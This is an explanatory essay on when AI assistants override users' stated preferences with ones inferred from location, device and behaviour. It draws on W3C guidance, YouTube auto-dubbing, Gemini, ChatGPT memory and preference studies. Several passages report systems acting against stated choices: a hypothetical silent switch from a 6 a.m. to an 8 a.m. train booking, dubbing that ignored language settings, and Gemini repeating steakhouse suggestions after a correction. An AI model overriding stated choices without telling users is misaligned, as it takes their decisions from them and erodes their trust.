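# When AI assistants should override stated user preferences with preferences inferred from context

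## What counts as overriding a stated preference

A stated preference is anything a user has told an AI assistant they want, whether by typing a request, choosing an option in a menu or saving an instruction such as "keep it short". Assistants also receive context signals, which are pieces of information that nobody gave them as an instruction, such as the country a connection comes from, the model of the phone or the record of earlier conversations. An inferred preference is the assistant's estimate of what the user wants, based on these signals.

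Stated and inferred preferences usually agree, or the inferred ones only add detail. When they conflict, the assistant has to follow one or the other. Strictly speaking, an override is an act against a stated preference within its scope, meaning the situations the user meant it to cover. People also use the word more loosely, saying an assistant "overrode" them when it guessed at something they had never mentioned or dropped an instruction that had expired. Those are different acts that need different justifications.

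### What users state

A current request is the user's most recent statement of a preference and usually the narrowest. For example, "Answer this one in French" covers one reply. A standing setting, such as a language menu or a page of written instructions, applies until the user changes it. A stored preference is anything the assistant keeps and applies to later requests. This includes settings, but memory is harder to classify because not everything in it came from the user as an instruction. *Memory in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, describes custom instructions as direct guidance from the user, while memory can also use information that builds up across conversations.

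An assistant that drops a remembered preference may have overridden the user if the user dictated it, but has only revised a guess if it inferred the preference itself. The wording of a memory doesn't show which happened, since "prefers concise answers" looks the same in both cases. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories that 80 people had donated. A search of the user messages behind these entries for phrases such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory" found an explicit request in 84 cases, about 4%. ChatGPT created the rest on its own, although the true share of requests may be a little higher because a keyword search misses those worded differently. Most of the unrequested entries were still not inventions, as 84% of all entries had a direct basis in what the user had written.

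The line between stating and implying a preference is also not sharp. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a preference explicit when the user specifies it directly and implicit when a system infers it from behaviour or context. It describes explicit preferences as informative but sparse. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested language models on four ways of expressing a preference: a direct statement, a mention among other content, a writing style, and a comment about a past experience. The models followed direct statements best and did noticeably worse on the last two.

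Sometimes a user states a fact, and the system has to infer the preference. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, lists "I live near San Francisco" as an implicit preference, since the user gives a location and the system infers a wish for local suggestions. *MAESTRO* (2026), a system that adapts an app's screens during a conversation, uses a stricter rule. It stores constraints and desires that people put into words, and it does not treat merely selecting an option as a preference. Under that rule, if someone taps a cinema near the station, the system does not infer that they will want one near the station next time.

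### What systems observe

Context signals come mainly from locale, device and behaviour. In software, a locale is a short code such as "en-GB" for British English. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Locale Data Markup Language (LDML)* (2026), a widely used technical standard, defines it as an identifier for a set of preferences "that tend to be shared across significant swaths of the world", such as date formats, currencies, measurement units and sorting order. W3C's *Language Tags and Locale Identifiers for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, says these sets cover details that users "might find too tedious to set individually".

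A locale is a stated preference when the user chooses it, but more often software infers it. DuckDuckGo guesses the global region of people who use its chat service, Duck.ai, from their internet address, and passes the time zone and a "preferred unit system" to the companies that run the models. The unit system is inferred from the region, so the user may never have expressed a preference about units. OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT* describes a menu that can hold either a default or a stated preference. On auto-detect, ChatGPT uses the language of the browser or device. This is a default, meaning what the system does when the user has stated nothing. If the user picks Korean from the list, the setting becomes a stated preference.

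Device signals include the phone model, the operating system and whether the person is using an app or a browser. Behaviour covers what someone has searched for, clicked on, bought or written about. A model can receive all of these together. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to print the notes it had received about him. The notes listed his location as the United States, but warned that this could be wrong if he was using a VPN (software that disguises a connection's origin). They also included his iPhone model, his local hour (6), his average message length and a breakdown of the topics of his last 121 messages, 29% of which were about creating images.

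### The Tokyo account

A hypothetical user has chosen English and metric units in an assistant's account settings. The user bought their phone in the United States, is connecting from Tokyo, and has searched the web in Japanese for the past month. The two settings are stated preferences. The phone, the connection and the searches are context signals, and they conflict with one another.

The settings settle less than one might expect:

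| Question | Do the settings settle it? |
|---|---|
| Language in which the assistant addresses the user | Yes: English |
| Kilometres or miles | Yes: kilometres |
| Celsius or Fahrenheit | Yes: Celsius, unless the user sets temperature separately |
| Currency for prices | No |
| 12-hour or 24-hour clock | No |
| Time zone for a reminder | No |
| Language of the web pages to search | No |
| Language of a note to the user's landlord | No |

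The Unicode Consortium's standard separates many of these questions in the same way, with individual keys for measurement system, temperature unit, currency, hour cycle, first day of the week and time zone, so a choice about one need not carry over to the rest. It also lets software combine the language of one place with the regional conventions of another. One of its examples is British English with American defaults for currency, calendar and units. A system could also record that the Tokyo user speaks English, uses metric units and otherwise follows Japanese conventions.

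An assistant that ignored the signals would still be guessing about what the user left unstated, though. When a locale has no region, the standard fills in a likely one before it looks up regional preferences, so plain "en" becomes "en-US". An assistant that followed only this rule would guess from the language setting alone that the Tokyo user's currency is dollars and show times on a 12-hour clock. W3C's *Is it a good idea to use the HTTP Accept-Language header* warns web developers against making this kind of guess from the language list that browsers send to websites. Someone whose browser is set to Mexican Spanish may live in the United States and need an American address form. W3C accepts the language list as a starting point on a first visit, provided that people can then correct what the site assumed.

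### Five acts that people call overriding

Filling a gap in a request does not override a stated preference. The Tokyo user asks what a taxi to the airport costs without naming a currency, and the assistant answers in yen. Filling gaps can still annoy people. Willison gave ChatGPT a photograph of a dog and asked for a pelican costume. ChatGPT added the costume and a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", which it said was partly because he had mentioned the town in earlier chats. This was a poor guess about something he had left open, and he needed only one sentence to have the sign removed.

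**Reading a statement's scope.** Suppose a user who has saved the fact that they are vegetarian asks for a barbecue menu for their father, who loves ribs. If the saved preference was about the user's own meals, suggesting ribs does not override it. Some systems record scope explicitly. Each record in *MAESTRO*, for example, lists the stages of a task to which the preference applies. Checking whether a preference matches the subject of a request is not enough to determine whether it applies. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that pairs a situation where a preference applies with one where it does not, reports that a relevance filter judged the preference relevant to both situations in 98.6% of pairs.

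An override can also look like a question of scope, because almost any departure from an instruction can pass as a narrow reading of it. The undated blog post *The Uselessness of the Accept-Language Header* describes Google search appearing in Spanish even though the user's account is set to English, and attributes this to location. Google keeps a separate search-language setting in each browser, so by the company's definition the account language may never have covered search, but the blogger plainly thought it did. Scope depends on what the user meant, so the way a company organizes its menus cannot alone decide whether a preference was overridden.

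**Updating an outdated statement.** In an example from OpenAI, a traveller tells ChatGPT, "I'm in Singapore and need a dinner recommendation for tonight." Weeks later, back in California, the same person asks for take-out that is still open. ChatGPT lists all-night places in Singapore, where it is 5:19 in the morning, when it relies on the outdated memory, and restaurants near the user's home once the memory is updated. The original statement applied only to that night. A later statement can also make an earlier one outdated, and *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how assistants use memory, marks an answer correct when it follows the newer preference over the older one. Updating is much less reliable when the only new evidence is behaviour. A month of Japanese searches might mean that the Tokyo user no longer prefers English, or that Japanese websites list more Tokyo dentists.

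**Correcting a slip.** A cook copies an American recipe and asks the assistant to preheat the oven to 350 °C. The recipe calls for 350 °F, about 177 °C, and few home ovens can reach 350 °C. Setting the oven to 177 °C contradicts the literal request but does what the cook meant to ask for, and the cook would be grateful for the change if shown it.

An assistant overrides a stated preference in the strict sense only when it acts against a choice the user still holds. Suppose a user asks for a seat on the 6 a.m. train, and the assistant books the 8 a.m. because the user has always travelled later. The user knew their own habits, had a reason to leave early this time, and still wants the 6 a.m. If the assistant doesn't mention the switch, this is a silent override, and the user may find out on the platform.

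It can be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether a real case counts as an override. In April 2026, regpath complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Is there an official OpenAI policy for inconsistent Pulse language output*, that Pulse, a daily update from ChatGPT, had arrived in English on six dates since late March. The user had set the account, phone and computer to Korean and wrote nearly all queries in Korean. The first reply from forum support mentioned "a mix of factors like device settings, app language, and context", and a later one accepted that the behaviour looked inconsistent and asked for more details. The user still wanted Korean, so the English updates went against their choice, but the exchange does not establish whether an inference or an ordinary bug caused them.

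### Two ways to get it wrong

The difference between these acts depends mostly on what the user meant and whether they still want it. The assistant has to estimate both, and it can err in either direction.

An override is wrong if the user still wanted what they had stated. Systems tend to make this mistake when they try to update an old preference that in fact still holds, or to correct a slip that was in fact a deliberate, unusual choice. Besides giving the user an unwelcome result, the system has remade their decision without them, often without access to their reasons. For example, the Tokyo user may want English because a colleague in Chicago has to read the same answers, which the system couldn't learn from the phone, the connection or the search history.

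A missed revision is the opposite failure, in which the system applies a stated preference after the situation has shown that it no longer holds or does not apply. The Singapore take-out list is one example, and ribless barbecue suggestions for the father would be another. This error is easy to overlook because the assistant has done as it was told. It also leaves users to keep their stated preferences up to date. The technology site Thurrott quotes OpenAI as saying that its older memory system relied on users to manage updates by hand, and that it could hold "I'm training for a marathon" next to "I sprained my ankle".

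People's interests shift often enough for this to matter. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) followed 1,554 sustained interests in records of real users' activity and found that 77% were reinforced over time while 13% faded. These figures rely on engagement, such as clicks and replies, as a sign of what people want. They measure how long interests last, not how often deliberate instructions go out of date. For example, someone who stops reading about running may still want distances in kilometres.

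Suppose two people have the Tokyo account, with identical settings, phones, connections and search histories. One chose English last week and still wants it. The other chose it years ago, has since come to prefer Japanese, and has never reopened the menu. An assistant that has only these settings and signals can't tell the two apart, so unless it asks, it will either wrongly override the first person's choice by answering in Japanese or miss the second person's change of preference by answering in English. Which mistake to risk depends on how many users of each kind there are, how much each mistake would harm them, and how much they would mind being asked.

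## What locale, device and behaviour can tell an assistant

The connection, phone and searches in the Tokyo account show what the user owns and does, and a system has to guess twice to infer a preference from them. It first guesses from the Tokyo connection that the user is in Tokyo, which is usually right. It then guesses that the user wants Japanese because most people there do. The second guess fails for anyone who differs from the majority, and people who have gone into a menu to change a setting are more likely than average to differ.

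### Language and location

When a browser requests a page, it sends an Accept-Language header, which lists language codes in order of preference. The header "en-US, en;q=0.9, ja;q=0.8" puts American English first, other kinds of English second and Japanese third. The q values are weights between 0 and 1, and a code without one has a weight of 1. A site that exists only in Korean and Japanese would send this reader the Japanese version, a process web developers call language negotiation. The browser takes the list from its own settings or the operating system's, and W3C notes that these have default values when installed. The same header may therefore come from a user who ranked the languages carefully or from one who never changed the defaults.

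Apps on a phone usually read the device language (the language of the phone's menus), which most owners pick once, when they set up the phone. Location usually comes from the internet address. Internet providers hold blocks of addresses, and commercial databases match each block to a country and often a city. The result is the place where the connection joins the public internet, which can be far from the user if a VPN is on or a roaming phone sends its data through its home network.

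These sources can disagree even when all are accurate, as the phone and the connection do in the Tokyo account. The header can also be wrong on its own. W3C's examples include a reader whose browser is in Spanish but who prefers technical articles in the original English, someone using a colleague's computer, and a traveller in an internet café abroad.

W3C accepts the browser's Accept-Language header as a starting point for choosing a language, but tells websites to be wary of guessing one from an internet address. Location helps with finding nearby services, but people don't always read in the language of the place where they are. Every page should also link to its other versions, with each language named in its own script, so that an English speaker who lands on a Persian page can find the English one. If the reader switches, the site should offer to remember the choice and let it override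 the browser settings from then on. A choice made on the site therefore comes first, the header second and the site's default last, and location isn't used. On an older page, W3C mentions the User-Agent header, which identifies the browser and sometimes its language version, as a substitute when the Accept-Language header is missing, but tells developers to use it "with extreme care".

Studio 24, a design agency that worked on W3C's website, found even the Accept-Language header unreliable, because in too many situations the browser's language was not the one the reader preferred. Its design therefore left an English page in English and showed people with French browsers a prompt to switch.

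The header may also become less informative. Tan (2025) proposed in *Intent to Ship* that Google's Chrome browser send only the user's top language, because an unusual combination of languages helps websites identify a person. Apple's Safari already did this in most cases. Other developers objected on behalf of multilingual users. Jeffrey Yasskin welcomed the gain in privacy, "but not at the cost of making them read content in a worse language", and Frank Tang expected the largest effects in India, South Africa, Singapore and Switzerland. If a Swiss reader's first language were Romansh and their second German, a site without a Romansh version would no longer receive the German preference, and would have to use its default language or choose one based on location.

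### YouTube's automatic dubbing

YouTube's automatic dubbing is a recent feature that appears to have chosen a language from the viewer's location. It transcribes a video, translates it and adds a synthetic voice track. YouTube formally launched it in December 2024, according to *Explaining auto dubbing* (Rijo, 2026). The German news site heise online reported in *YouTube auto-dubbing* that viewers with German internet addresses heard English videos in German, whatever language they had chosen for YouTube's menus or their operating system. It concluded that Google was apparently going by the internet address alone. Viewers had no setting to turn dubbing off. They could switch a video back to its original audio, but in heise online's tests the next dubbed video started in German again.

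YouTube could reply that the menu language was never meant to cover audio. That defence is weaker for viewers who had switched the audio track, since they had made a choice about audio itself, although YouTube might still treat it as a choice about one video.

In February 2026 YouTube introduced a setting for preferred languages. It already chose a default from each viewer's watch history, according to its announcement, *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing*. Buddhika Kottahachchi, who leads the product, said that the system tries to play originals to viewers who understand them, though PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that it doesn't always infer correctly which languages a viewer understands. Watch history is better evidence than an internet address because it reflects what people actually listen to, but it is weaker when it includes dubs that started automatically. YouTube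 (2026) also reported that over 6 million people a day watched at least ten minutes of dubbed video in December 2025, but engagement with a default doesn't show that people wanted it.

The setting fixes the most common complaint, because an English speaker in Berlin who lists English now hears English videos in English. YouTube's help page *Watch videos in your preferred language* confirms that the list is separate from the app language and location settings. Viewers still can't turn dubbing off altogether, as *Here's Why You Might Be Hearing AI Voice-Overs On YouTube* (Corbett, 2026) reported on 21 November. Videos in languages outside the list play dubbed by default where a dub exists, so someone who likes Korean dramas in Korean with English subtitles would have to list Korean as a preferred language. Titles and descriptions would then stay in Korean too, because the same list controls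 them.

Viewers outside English-speaking countries who understand English are the most exposed to wrong guesses. According to YouTube's *Use automatic dubbing*, the company dubs English videos into 20 languages but dubs videos in most other languages only into English.

### Devices

Browsers identify themselves, and usually the device's operating system, to each site they visit. Sites can also read details of the graphics hardware. PPC Land reports that the Brave browser began disguising these hardware details in August 2026 because tracking scripts rely on them.

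Some inferences from a device are nearly certain. An Android phone can't run iPhone apps, so an assistant can infer that someone using one needs Android apps. To infer income or taste, however, a company has to group past customers by device, calculate each group's average spending, and use that average as an estimate for the next visitor with the same device.

The best-known case dates from 2012, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the travel site Orbitz had found Mac users spending as much as 30% more a night on hotels than Windows users. Orbitz had started to show Mac users different, and sometimes more expensive, hotels. The company said it did not charge the two groups different prices for the same room, and visitors could still sort the results by price.

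The average may well have been accurate, but it combined people who like expensive hotels with people whose employers were paying. Orbitz would also have applied it to someone using a borrowed or second-hand Mac. Showing that person expensive hotels first would rely on a poor guess, while booking one at $160 a night after they asked for a room under $100 would override their stated preference.

Other device settings are themselves stated preferences. Phones and computers have a reduced motion setting in their accessibility menus, and browsers pass it on so that websites can leave out animations. Some people turn it on because movement on a screen makes them dizzy, others because it distracts them. An assistant can follow the setting without knowing the reason, but inferring a balance disorder from it would be a doubtful guess about the user's health.

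A setting may not reflect a choice, however. Funaki (2026), in *ブラウザ版YouTubeの全画面で字幕が勝手に出る、「言語が一致しないとき」をオフで回避（iPhone）*, investigated a relative's complaint that captions kept coming back on an iPhone when a YouTube video went full screen, even after the relative had switched them off in the player. The cause was an accessibility setting that turns captions on when languages don't match, and Funaki thinks its effect in full screen may be a bug. Both the setting and the tap on the captions button look like stated preferences, but the tap is more recent and concerns the video on the screen. Someone who has to ask where the captions are coming from probably never intended the setting as a preference.

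### Behaviour

Behaviour reveals much more about a user than locale or device does. Companies can use it to estimate a user's age as well as their tastes, but single actions are easy to misread. A person who has a letter translated into French may be learning the language or may just be writing to a French landlord.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a language model list lasting traits of users from real and synthetic chatbot conversations, then asked annotators whether the conversations supported each trait. The annotators judged an additional 22% of the traits from real conversations to be problematic. In 53.9% of the cases they marked as uncertain, the model had overgeneralized, for example by recording that a user "is learning French" after one translation request. In another 16.1%, it had mistaken details of a task for facts about the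 user, for example by recording five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter. These shares are rough because the annotators agreed only modestly with one another. When a small model trained on their judgments sent doubtful traits back for revision, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90% in a test of 250 traits.

Google has described similar mistakes in Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's email, photos, searches and YouTube history. In the January announcement, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) warned that Gemini might see hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course and assume they love golf, when they only go because of their son. In a companion paper, *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) added that Gemini might suggest heavy metal concerts to someone who had bought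 tickets as a present for their brother, or plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them at home.

Woodward advises users to correct Gemini by typing, for instance, "I don't like golf". But Venkatachary acknowledges that the model sometimes misses corrections. In one example, a user tells it, "I don't usually eat steak," and gets another steakhouse recommendation a week later. Gemini is then following an older inference over a preference the user has stated. The paper describes mistakes Google knows about but gives no error rates.

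Error rates are easier to measure with simulated users, because the researchers know what each one is supposed to want. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 fictional users who mostly reveal their preferences while asking for something else, for example by mentioning what they eat in an email they want polished. Six OpenAI models then had to answer later requests in a way that suited the user. In the multiple-choice version, all four answers were reasonable but only one fitted the user, so random guessing would score 25%.

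| What the model had to get right | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A preference that fits a stereotype of people like the user | 48.9% |
| A neutral preference | 41.6% |
| A preference that goes against the stereotype | 33.0% |
| The user's own preferences | 42.1% |
| Telling other people's preferences from the user's | 17.5% |

The researchers sorted preferences into the first three rows by having a model guess what sort of person would hold each one, then comparing that guess with the actual user. The conversations contained evidence for every kind of preference, so the 16-point gap suggests that the models partly relied on what people like the user usually prefer. The last figure varied widely, by 11.7 points either way, but it fits Google's concert-ticket example. Removing irrelevant conversations from the history did not improve accuracy significantly, which suggests that the models had more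 trouble interpreting the evidence than finding it.

These were 2025 models, and training can improve the results. After training on similar data, the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 53.8% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. But GPT-5 generated the conversations, and real ones may be harder to interpret, as Zhang and colleagues found.

A system can also infer one opinion from another. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes that were typical of either Republican or Democratic voters in the United States, without naming a party. They supplied the opinions through custom instructions or memory, then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers for the Republican profile used "economy" and "local" more, and those for the Democratic profile used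 "democracy" and "global" more. Asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT included church programmes and secure borders for one Republican version, and universal education and renewable energy for its Democratic counterpart. That Republican profile contained nothing about borders, and someone who supports gun rights may also support more immigration.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The researchers used three accounts and one model, GPT-4o, and asked most questions only once per profile, so some of the differences could be chance. They also measured how much vocabulary the answers shared, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The two Republican versions, one using custom instructions and one using memory, averaged 0.23, no higher than the 0.24 between the Republican and Democratic memory versions. The finding therefore rests mainly on the researchers' reading of the answers.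 Answers about climate change and recent science differed little.

The stored profiles were uneven too. ChatGPT saved support for diversity programmes to memory at the first mention, but it saved nothing from 20 prompts opposing them until the researchers explicitly told it to remember.

### Typical and atypical users

An inference that is right about most people can still be a poor reason to override what one of them has said. In a W3C example, a shop receives a header that contains only "de", for German, and assumes that the visitor pays in euros. Germany has about 83 million people and Austria 8 million, while Switzerland has some 5 million German speakers, so the guess is wrong for only 5.4% of these people. But it is wrong for the same people every time, so a customer in Zurich will see the wrong currency on every visit until the shop lets them change it.

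The problem is worse when the person has stated a preference. Take 10,000 people connecting from Tokyo, and suppose that 9,500 of them want answers in Japanese and 500 want English. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Of those who want English, 90% have chosen it in the settings. So have 2% of those who want Japanese, perhaps years ago. That makes 450 people who have the English setting and want English, and 190 who have it but want Japanese. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that someone with the English setting wants English:

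P(wants English | English setting) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.70

A system that went by location alone would answer everyone in Japanese and be right for 95% of the 10,000 people. But it would be wrong for 450 of the 640 people with the English setting, or 70%. Overrides happen only when a statement and an inference conflict, so what matters is the system's accuracy in those cases, which can be very low even when its overall accuracy is high.

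The Tokyo user has also searched in Japanese for a month. Suppose that 80% of the people in Tokyo who want Japanese answers search this way, as do 40% of those who want English, because local shops and clinics have Japanese websites. That leaves 180 of the 450 who want English and 152 of the 190 who want Japanese. The chance that this user wants English falls from 70% to 180/332, or 54%. The searches are some evidence that the user wants Japanese, but not strong evidence, because people living in Tokyo have reason to search in Japanese whichever language they prefer.

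A badly designed system could reach a very different answer from the same facts. It might use the rate for everyone in the world who prefers English, only 1% of whom search mostly in Japanese. It would then estimate that 4.5 of the 450 do so, against the same 152, and put the chance that this user wants English at about 3%. This counts Tokyo twice, once as the location and again through the searches that living there leads to. Time zone, local news and restaurant bookings would add to the error in the same way, until the system calculated that the user almost certainly wanted Japanese.

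## Whether statements or behaviour better predict what people want

The Tokyo calculation used a language setting and a month of searches as evidence of what one person wanted. Economists have traditionally given more weight to evidence like the searches. Under the principle of revealed preference, an observer infers people's preferences from the choices they make when other options are available. If someone walks past a cheap café every morning to buy coffee at an expensive one, the observer concludes that they prefer the expensive one, whatever they say about saving money. Companies that run recommendation feeds rely on the same principle when they count a click or a finished video as a sign that the person wanted it. *Are Revealed Preferences All You Need for AI Alignment?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) examines the principle's use in AI, where the alternative is to go by what people say.

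### The case for behaviour

People leave things out when they say what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. The traveller cared about layovers but didn't think to mention them, though past bookings might have shown this preference.

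Ellis and Huang tested the idea on 267 American adults, with real money at stake. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, for example a certain prize or a four-in-five chance of a larger one. With those choices on the screen, they then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. Finally, they made 13 similar new choices. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 either the earlier choices or the written instructions, and counted how many of the new choices it predicted correctly.

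| What the model received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the participant's earlier choices | 73% |
| The 13 earlier choices themselves | 74% |

As few as two earlier choices worked as well as the written instructions, provided they came from the harder questions. The third row suggests that the problem was how participants wrote their instructions, not language itself. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while the participants' averaged 239. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56% picked the more accurate one (excluding ties), which is not reliably better than chance.

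A three-point advantage is a weak reason to override someone's instructions, though. The two agents disagreed on 25% of the questions, and the whole gap comes from those cases. Each question had only two options, so exactly one agent was right in each disagreement. Out of every 25 disagreements, the agent with the choices was right about 14 times and the agent with the instructions about 11 times. An assistant that overrode instructions whenever past choices contradicted them would do slightly better on average, but about 44% of its overrides would be wrong.

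The experiment also scored both agents against later choices, which favours behaviour. If people choose in ways they would reject on reflection, an agent that copies them gets credit for it. This matters because the agent based on choices did better mainly for participants who broke the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Such a person might choose a certain prize over a probable larger one, but switch to the larger prize when the chances of both are cut by the same factor. For participants who never broke the theory, the two agents did about equally well. Ellis and Huang suggest that the others have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. But some of their choices may be mistakes, which an agent that copied them faithfully would repeat.

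### Mistakes, exposure and other people's presents

Mistakes are common even when choosing is easy and nobody has a reason to misreport. In *Menu Design Meets Market Design*, Caspari, Hild and colleagues (2026) had participants make fifteen choices among bundles of tasks, with incentives to choose the ones they preferred. Afterwards, the researchers unexpectedly let them swap each choice for an alternative they had turned down. Participants reversed about one choice in six. Almost one in five involved a bundle that was objectively worse than another on offer. Breaking a large menu into a series of two-way choices didn't help.

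Statements have the same problem. Caspari and colleagues cite New York City's high-school admissions, in which families submit a ranked list of schools. About 7% of families apply again after learning their result, and more than 70% of those reverse part of their earlier ranking. If a single choice and a single ranking are both this unreliable, a system should not readily treat one new click as a change of mind.

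Random mistakes matter less as the record of someone's behaviour grows, because they tend to cancel out. Errors from exposure are harder to correct, because people can only click on what a platform has shown them. Their history therefore partly reflects the platform's earlier guesses, as with YouTube's automatic dubs. A larger record also doesn't correct errors from choices made for other people, such as the concert tickets in Google's example, and it makes those errors worse if someone buys such presents regularly.

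### Two selves and one feed

Impulsive choices pose a different problem, because they are the user's own and the user may repeat them for years. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the analogy of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

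Their model gives a user two selves. The reflective self thinks ahead and knows what it wants from a visit to a feed. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. A visit works as follows:

1. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth *v* to it on average. The same time spent on something else would be worth *W*.
2. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective self wants to go on. Otherwise it has had enough, and later items are worth nothing to it.
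3. Each item has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self. When that happens, the user moves to the next item without deciding to. The reflective self can leave only after an item that fails to hook.
4. Before opening the feed, the reflective self works out what a visit is worth on average, including the part it won't control, and stays away if the answer is negative.

The part of the visit that the user wants lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each one brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. The unwanted part lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs *W* in lost time. As long as the user visits at all:

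Welfare per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Raising *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, therefore makes visits longer and worse. For example, suppose we use the invented values *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9. The wanted part of a visit then averages 10 items and is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5.

| Chance that an item hooks the user (*p*) | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
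|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that tests different feeds and keeps whichever holds people longest will move down this table. Every change looks like an improvement until visits reach 15 items, when they are worth nothing to the user. After one more change in the same direction, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and they remark that people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

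Longer visits can also benefit users. If *p* stays at 0 and better content raises *q* from 0.9 to about 0.929, visits again average 14 items, but they are worth 7 instead of 1. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these two feeds apart. The platform in the model aims only to make its users better off, but it harms them because it assumes that they want whatever they keep consuming.

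In the model, making a feed more moreish can still benefit users, since the things that hook people are often enjoyable too. Suppose that each increase of 0.1 in *p* also adds 0.04 to *v*. Welfare then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 when *p* is 0.5, before falling to zero at a *p* of about 0.9, where visits are longest, at 18.6 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare only up to that peak.

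The most debatable step is counting the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. Someone could reply that they truly want an evening of silly videos and only think they ought to want to read more. The mathematics can't settle which preference is real, but it does show that a record of behaviour can't either, because a person who truly wants the videos would leave the same record as one who watches them despite truly wanting to read. With a chat assistant, a user may also send six messages because the first five answers were wrong.

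### Twitter's engagement ranking

Researchers can get around this by asking people about the items a feed has chosen for them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) did this with Twitter, now X. Twitter's main timeline ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, such as by replying, retweeting or lingering. In Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the newest tweets first, which means they preferred it by the standard of revealed preference.

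In February 2023, 806 users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants went through both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium.

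| Measure | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's or another political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side afterwards | −0.17 SD |

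Engagement was a slightly better guide than recency to what people said they wanted for tweets in general, but a worse one for political tweets. This roughly fits the two-selves model if political anger is one of the things people find hard to resist. Another explanation is that people don't like to admit in a survey that they enjoy angry tweets.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person, using the ten tweets from the same set that the person had said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's timeline, but almost entirely because it left out tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's timeline. So the participants weren't simply giving high-minded answers, and a feed that followed their statements could have shown them less from people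 they disagreed with.

The third timeline was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would be glad to see. Platforms seldom get this kind of answer from users, and they don't always act on it when they do.

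### What people ask for and what they reward

What people say they want from AI answers in general is a poor guide to what they prefer in particular answers. The evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first used sliders to rate how important it was that an AI model be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then usually held about six conversations. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these scores, given by 1,396 people to answers from 21 models.

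Length was the strongest influence found, although none of the sliders covered it. Among answers to the same message, an answer one standard deviation longer than average scored 5.56 points higher. Relevance to the message raised the score by 3.69 points and lists and headings by 1.93, while refusals and disclaimers lowered it by 2.14. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference, although participants had given safety an average importance of 80 out of 100.

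Chen and colleagues had also picked a measurable feature of the text to stand for each of seven qualities on the sliders. People who ranked a quality higher would be expected to reward the matching feature more. The average difference was 0.09 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Poor measures explain part of the mismatch between people's stated priorities and their scores. For example, the researchers used numbers and capitalized words to measure whether an answer was "factual and informative", but these barely tracked how informative people found it. When the researchers instead used other participants' average opinion of each model, the priorities did match the scores, by 0.85 points. Somebody who puts creativity first does tend to prefer models that other people find creative. But the slider doesn't show whether they want 50 words or 300, or whether they like bullet points,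 which an assistant has to decide in every answer.

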